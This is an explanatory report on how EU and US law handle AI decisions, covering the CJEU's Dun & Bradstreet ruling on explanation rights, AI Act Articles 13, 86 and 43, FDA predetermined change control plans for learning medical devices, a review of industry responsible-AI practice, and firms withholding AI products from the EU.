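The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, settled the main point on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about a phone contract costing €10 a month. A mobile operator had refused the contract to a woman known as CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. When she asked how it had reached that rating, the agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it sent her a score that instead suggested very good credit.

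An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not explained enough. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already complied, and CK went back to court. An expert appointed by the second court wanted her to receive the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers. The judges asked the Court of Justice how much of this information EU law required the agency to disclose.

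The Court held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. The company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. It cannot use the system's complexity as an excuse. Handing over a complex formula or a detailed account of every step does not satisfy the duty, because most people would understand neither. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result. For the invented lender, that would be the statement about 7.5 more income or 5 less debt.

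Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. Under the ruling, a company that considers information secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the list of scores the expert wanted. Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

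The Court left the outcome of CK's case to the Austrian judges, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025). The right also depends on the decision being automated. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court read that condition broadly, ruling that an automated score counts as a decision if it plays a determining role in what another company then does. If a human official makes a real decision and the software only assists, the GDPR right usually does not apply.

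### Articles 13 and 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act partly fills this gap. The Commission's 2021 draft gave affected people no right to an explanation, and AlgoSoc notes that the right was added to the later text with little discussion. The Act now has one article on what providers must tell deployers and another on what deployers must tell the people they make decisions about.

| | Who receives the information | Who must give it | What it covers |
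|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | A person subject to an automated decision with significant effects | The company responsible for processing the data | The procedure and principles actually applied to that person's data |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The deployer of a high-risk system | The provider | How to interpret the system's output, and its capabilities, limits and risks |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A person significantly affected by a decision based on a listed high-risk system | The deployer | The system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements |

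Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The European Commission's *Article 13* page lists what the instructions for deployers must contain, including the system's expected accuracy, known circumstances that could create risks, and measures for human oversight. The instructions must also describe the system's ability to supply information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". A provider could probably comply with an opaque model and good instructions. The article gives rejected applicants no right to demand anything.

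Under Article 86, a person affected by a decision, such as an applicant, can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations". According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, this one can apply when a human makes the final decision with AI advice. AlgoSoc gives the example of public bodies that use software to pick out possible fraud cases for officials to investigate.

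The Article 86 right covers only the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, except those concerning critical infrastructure. A patient therefore has no such right over cancer-detection software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. EU or national law can restrict the right further, and it doesn't apply where other EU law, such as the GDPR, already provides the same thing. Nor does it apply if the provider successfully classes a listed system as posing no significant risk. AlgorithmWatch and its partner organisations object that, since the 2026 amendments, the public register no longer has to show the provider's reasons for that classification.

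Article 86 formally applies from 2 August 2026, the date given on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* page. The amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* postpones the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. But the postponed sections include Article 6, which determines what counts as high-risk.

Article 86 has no practical effect until Article 6 applies, because no system is legally high-risk before then. The Commission explained this to member states in a December 2025 presentation, which the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025) reproduces. The Commission was describing its proposal, but its reasoning still holds because the final law postpones the same sections. Until 2 December 2027, a person who receives an adverse decision has to rely on the GDPR or national law. Some will have to do so for longer because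 of the exemption for systems already on the market.

### How far the duties reach

None of these provisions entitles a customer to a full account of a model or bans opaque models outright. The Court of Justice even treated a bare formula as a poor explanation. Companies are more likely to have to disclose details to an authority or a judge, who can examine a trade secret without publishing it. "AI Regulation Is Coming" therefore appears to exaggerate the burden of explaining decisions, at least under current European law.

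These duties would often not apply to lending like MYbank's, the article's main example. The AI Act's credit category covers the creditworthiness of natural persons, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), and the GDPR also protects people rather than companies. A European lender that copied MYbank would have to explain its decisions to a self-employed baker but generally not to an incorporated bakery.

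An explanation must also be true, which is a stricter requirement than being clear. A company must describe the principles it "actually applied", so a SHAP chart or a simplified model that gives the wrong reasons could fail that test even if the applicant understands it. The company can reduce this risk by choosing an interpretable model, or by testing each counterfactual on the model that made the decision, which is possible only if it has kept that version.

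## Algorithms that keep learning and the controls companies need

A lender can't always rerun the model it used to refuse a loan, because the model may have changed by the time the applicant complains. In continuous learning, software adjusts a model using data that arrive while the model is in use. The invented small-business lender refused an applicant who scored 85 against a pass mark of 100. Suppose a year of repayment data then suggests that income should count for more in the formula, and the software raises its weight from 2 to 2.5.

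The applicant has an income of 60, so the score rises by 30 points to 115 and the lender now approves the loan, although nothing about the business has changed. An auditor who tested the first formula for bias checked a formula the lender no longer uses. If a regulator approved the system because of that test, the approval was also based on the old formula.

### Locking an algorithm or letting it learn

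Candelon and colleagues told executives to decide whether to allow continuous learning at all. An algorithm that keeps learning can become more accurate, but it can also produce unexpected outcomes, so they suggested that companies consider locking it when the stakes are high. Candelon and Evgeniou cited Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016 and was posting racist messages within a day. They also cited Amazon's résumé-screening tool, which is a weaker example because the tool picked up its bias from past applications, and locking it would only have preserved that bias.

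A locked algorithm can also get worse, though neither companion article mentions this. Its formula stays the same while the world changes, so it needs monitoring too. For example, if interest rates double, debts that a business could once manage may ruin it, and the lender's old formula will approve loans that it should refuse.

As a middle course, a company can retrain the model every few months, test it and release it as a new locked version. The company gets much of the improvement from continuous learning and always has a fixed version to audit and explain. The model adapts more slowly, but this matters less for small-business loans than for fraud detection, where criminals may change tactics within days.

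### The FDA's change control plans

Candelon and Evgeniou wrote in 2021 that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, approved only algorithms that don't evolve during use. They didn't mention that the agency had proposed an alternative in April 2019 and made it part of an action plan in January 2021, almost eight months before their column.

Under the alternative, called a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, the FDA reviews them together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make them without applying again. Congress wrote this arrangement into law in December 2022. The FDA explained what to file in nonbinding guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), and issued the current version in August 2025.

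The plan starts with a description of each change, the reason for it, how often the manufacturer expects to update the device and whether every device will get the same update. It then sets out a protocol for collecting data and for retraining, testing and releasing the model, with pass marks fixed in advance. The last part is an impact assessment, which covers the benefits and risks of the changes and how the tests will keep the device safe.

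Suppose a company sells software that finds lung nodules on scans from two brands of scanner, and plans to add a third. Its protocol might require the retrained model to find at least 92% of nodules in scans from hospitals that supplied none of the training data. The company can release and record the update if the model finds 93%, but releasing it would breach the plan if the model finds only 90%. The FDA generally regards a device that departs from its plan as "adulterated and misbranded", and can respond with seizure or an injunction.

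The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Suitable changes include retraining on the same type of data to improve performance, making the device compatible with new equipment, and tailoring it to a subgroup of the patients it already covers. The device has to keep its intended use, so the lung software could not start diagnosing heart disease under its plan. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new application. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the current guidance includes a flowchart to help manufacturers decide.

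Another rule limits gradual drift. Manufacturers bring many devices to the US market by showing that they are equivalent to an older device. If the older device has a change control plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version from before any changes under that plan. Updates therefore can't be part of the comparison unless the FDA has examined them in a later application.

The guidance covers both automatic software updates and those made by staff. For automatic updates, though, the FDA promises only to consider a plan, and it suggests that manufacturers set boundaries the updates can't cross. The 2021 statement is therefore out of date, but a device that learns without limits would still not fit the FDA's system.

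Generative AI is harder to regulate because its outputs vary and no test can cover them all. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for public comments on how to regulate medical devices that use it. One idea, which Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target*, is to accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz, a specialist in device regulation, is sceptical because the agency has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it. Lenz also criticises the FDA's discussion paper for not explaining how a manufacturer should develop the requirements its pass marks are based on when outputs vary.

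Manufacturers may also have to monitor the foundation model their product is built on, according to *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI*, a summary by the law firm Katten. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance is among the FDA's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

### Planned changes under the AI Act

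The AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems. It defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment and that affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. After such a change, the system counts as new and needs another conformity assessment. Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that keep learning. According to the European Commission's *Recital 128* page, changes from learning don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them at the start.

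Suppose the invented lender serves sole traders, which makes its credit model high-risk. The provider might state in the first assessment that the weight on income can move between 1.8 and 2.6, and test the model across that range. A move to 2.5 would then not need a new assessment, but a move to 3 probably would.

In the American system, the FDA reviews a device manufacturer's plan. The main difference under the AI Act is that credit-scoring and recruitment providers assess themselves, so they approve their own limits. They have an incentive to set wide limits to avoid reassessment later. National authorities can challenge the result, but usually only once the system is on the market.

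Article 15 requires providers of systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, a problem known as a feedback loop. A lender, for instance, sees repayments only from the businesses it approves. If its model wrongly refuses young firms, the lender never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake, and each round of learning can reinforce the bias. The lender could, for example, approve a small random sample of the firms it would otherwise refuse and see how many repay.

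Under Article 72, providers must also follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on a system's performance throughout its life. This duty also covers locked systems, so it should help providers notice when a credit model has become outdated.

### Updates that are hard to classify

It can be hard to tell a routine update from a substantial modification. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a June 2026 paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool to rank job applicants. If the retailer starts using the tool to assess its own employees for promotion, adds their attendance records and introduces video analysis, it has probably made a substantial modification. It then becomes the provider of the modified system and takes on a provider's duties.

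Smaller changes are less clear-cut. The retailer might retrain the tool on the past year's applications, which could change its accuracy for different demographic groups. Or it might adjust the scoring weights on the vendor's settings page, which alters the risks without changing any code.

The vendor might also replace the general-purpose model inside the tool with a newer version. CERRE concludes that whether this requires a new assessment depends on whether the first one anticipated the upgrade. A vendor can hardly assess a model that another company hasn't built yet, but it could commit to tests that any replacement must pass, similar to the approach in the FDA's protocols. The Act doesn't specify whether that would be enough.

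A change to one AI system can also cause problems in others that use its output. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses software that estimates the risk of surgery. Other vendors' systems use that estimate to suggest doses of anaesthetic and to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The first vendor releases a planned update that makes the estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The other systems now receive different inputs from those their vendors tested, and may perform worse. Article 72 requires providers to analyse interactions with other AI systems where relevant, but they can do so only if they know about the update. The Act contains little about how companies should notify each other.

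CERRE recommends that EU guidelines leave routine updates outside the rules as far as possible. It also suggests that the AI Office consider checking periodically whether many small updates have added up to a substantial one. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series that includes the paper. Companies like these would benefit from a narrow definition of substantial modification, which is a reason for caution about the first recommendation. Their involvement matters less for the paper's examples, which anyone can check against the Act's text.

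### The controls the authors advised

Candelon and his co-authors expected that companies would need new processes and staff to keep algorithms within authorised limits. Most of their advice now has a counterpart in the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems.

| Advice in 2021 | Closest duty in the AI Act | Main limit of that duty |
|---|---|---|
| Audit algorithms | Conformity assessment before sale or use | Providers of credit and hiring systems assess themselves |
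| Keep documentation | Technical documentation and automatic logs | Mainly for authorities and assessors |
| Monitor systems in use | Article 72 for providers, with a lighter monitoring duty for deployers | Providers depend partly on deployers for data |
| Assess impacts | Article 27, on fundamental rights | Covers public bodies and some private deployers, such as lenders, but not most private employers |
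| Appoint "sentinel" staff | Deployers must assign competent people to oversee the system | No separate team required |
| Widen the chief risk officer's role | None | The company decides who is in charge |

New York City's hiring rule is closer to what most people would call an audit because it requires an independent auditor. The advice about chief risk officers makes sense for a bank, which already has one and manages the risks of its credit models. A small software firm may not have one, and the Act lets it give the job to someone else.

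Frequent testing would surely add to costs, as Candelon and Evgeniou warned, but their example, a 2017 New York City law, didn't require companies to test anything. By their own description, it set up a task force to make recommendations about automated decisions.

### Whether expected rules led companies to invest

Some companies had begun this work before any AI law required it. According to the companion articles, the American mortgage company Freddie Mac had appointed AI ethics officers, and Google, Microsoft, BMW and Deutsche Telekom were developing formal AI policies. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) examines how far such work had spread by reviewing 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who work on AI in companies.

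In the earlier studies, fairness testing and documentation usually depended on individuals who cared about them. Studies since 2023 describe specialised jobs, internal audits and established testing procedures. Practitioners often told managers that they needed responsible AI work to comply with existing or expected rules, including the AI Act, and the reviewers found that this argument worked. Awareness was consistently higher in studies of European practitioners, who often attributed it to EU regulation, especially the GDPR.

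The evidence comes mostly from what employees told researchers. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average, and only two ran controlled experiments. This evidence doesn't measure how much companies spent because of expected regulation. Generative AI spread during the same years, and customers asked for more transparency, so companies had other reasons to act. The sample is heavily Western, with participants from Asia in only nine studies. Five of the nine reviewers work for Microsoft, one of the companies discussed.

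However, more than 120 of the studies in the review reported that companies gave responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Teams were short of staff and time, and start-ups had particular difficulty. In finance, recruitment and healthcare, where privacy and discrimination laws already applied, companies often formally required fairness testing without assigning anyone who knew how to do it. Deng and colleagues warn of "symbolic compliance", in which a company creates committees and documents that change little about its products.

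Expected regulation probably helped employees get new roles and budgets. There is much less evidence that those roles made the systems fairer or safer. The review also stops three months before the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, so it can't show whether companies cut back once the pressure eased.

### Preparing for rules that move

The delay makes early preparation look less attractive than it did in 2021. A company ready for the original August 2026 deadline finished sixteen months early and may have to redo some of the work when the missing standards appear. Formal compliance files are the obvious work to postpone until the standards are clearer.

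Other preparation is useful whatever happens to the timetable. A lender that keeps old model versions, test results and records of its training data can use them to answer a GDPR request or a discrimination claim today, and will need most of them for the AI Act. The 2021 advice therefore remains more useful for basic record-keeping and monitoring than for detailed compliance with a particular draft.

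The Act exempts systems already on the market until their design changes significantly, which gives some companies a new reason to lock their algorithms. Its recitals equate a significant change with a substantial modification. The exception for continuous learning covers planned changes that the provider declared in a conformity assessment, but a system sold before the deadline may never have had one, so it is unclear how the exception would help. A cautious provider might leave an old model unchanged even when retraining would make it fairer.

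### Regional versions and market withdrawal

Candelon and colleagues expected the same algorithm to end up in different versions in different places, because a version that learns from local data will drift away from its counterparts elsewhere and local rules will require further changes. They thought the cost might lead some companies to abandon markets.

Different versions don't always need separate approvals. The FDA allows a manufacturer to propose local adaptations, such as for a particular hospital, if the plan explains which local conditions justify them. The manufacturer still has to test and track every version, so "AI Regulation Is Coming" was right about the extra work.

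Candelon and Evgeniou cited the game developer Uber Entertainment as an example of a company withdrawing from a market, and said it had stayed away from the EU after the GDPR. The GDPR is a privacy law rather than an AI law, and it took effect in 2018, not 2019 as they wrote.

Two later cases fit the forecast better. In June 2024 Apple announced that it would not release its Apple Intelligence features to EU users that year, citing the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large technology platforms. It released them on iPhones in the EU the following spring. Meta went further in September 2024, using the licence for its Llama 3.2 models to withhold the image-processing versions from individuals and companies based in the EU, although Europeans could still use products that others had built with them. Meta had earlier blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment in Europe.

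Both companies had an interest in portraying EU rules as harmful, so their explanations call for some caution, but the restrictions were real. The restrictions support the forecast that regulation would divide markets, though they don't show that the AI Act's high-risk rules will do so, since those rules had not begun to apply. Apple's case also suggests that a regional gap can be temporary.

Regulators can narrow such gaps by agreeing on common methods. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* reports that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum has issued guidance on change control plans for software to help harmonise national rules. If the forum's members adopt it, a manufacturer could use much the same plan in several countries.
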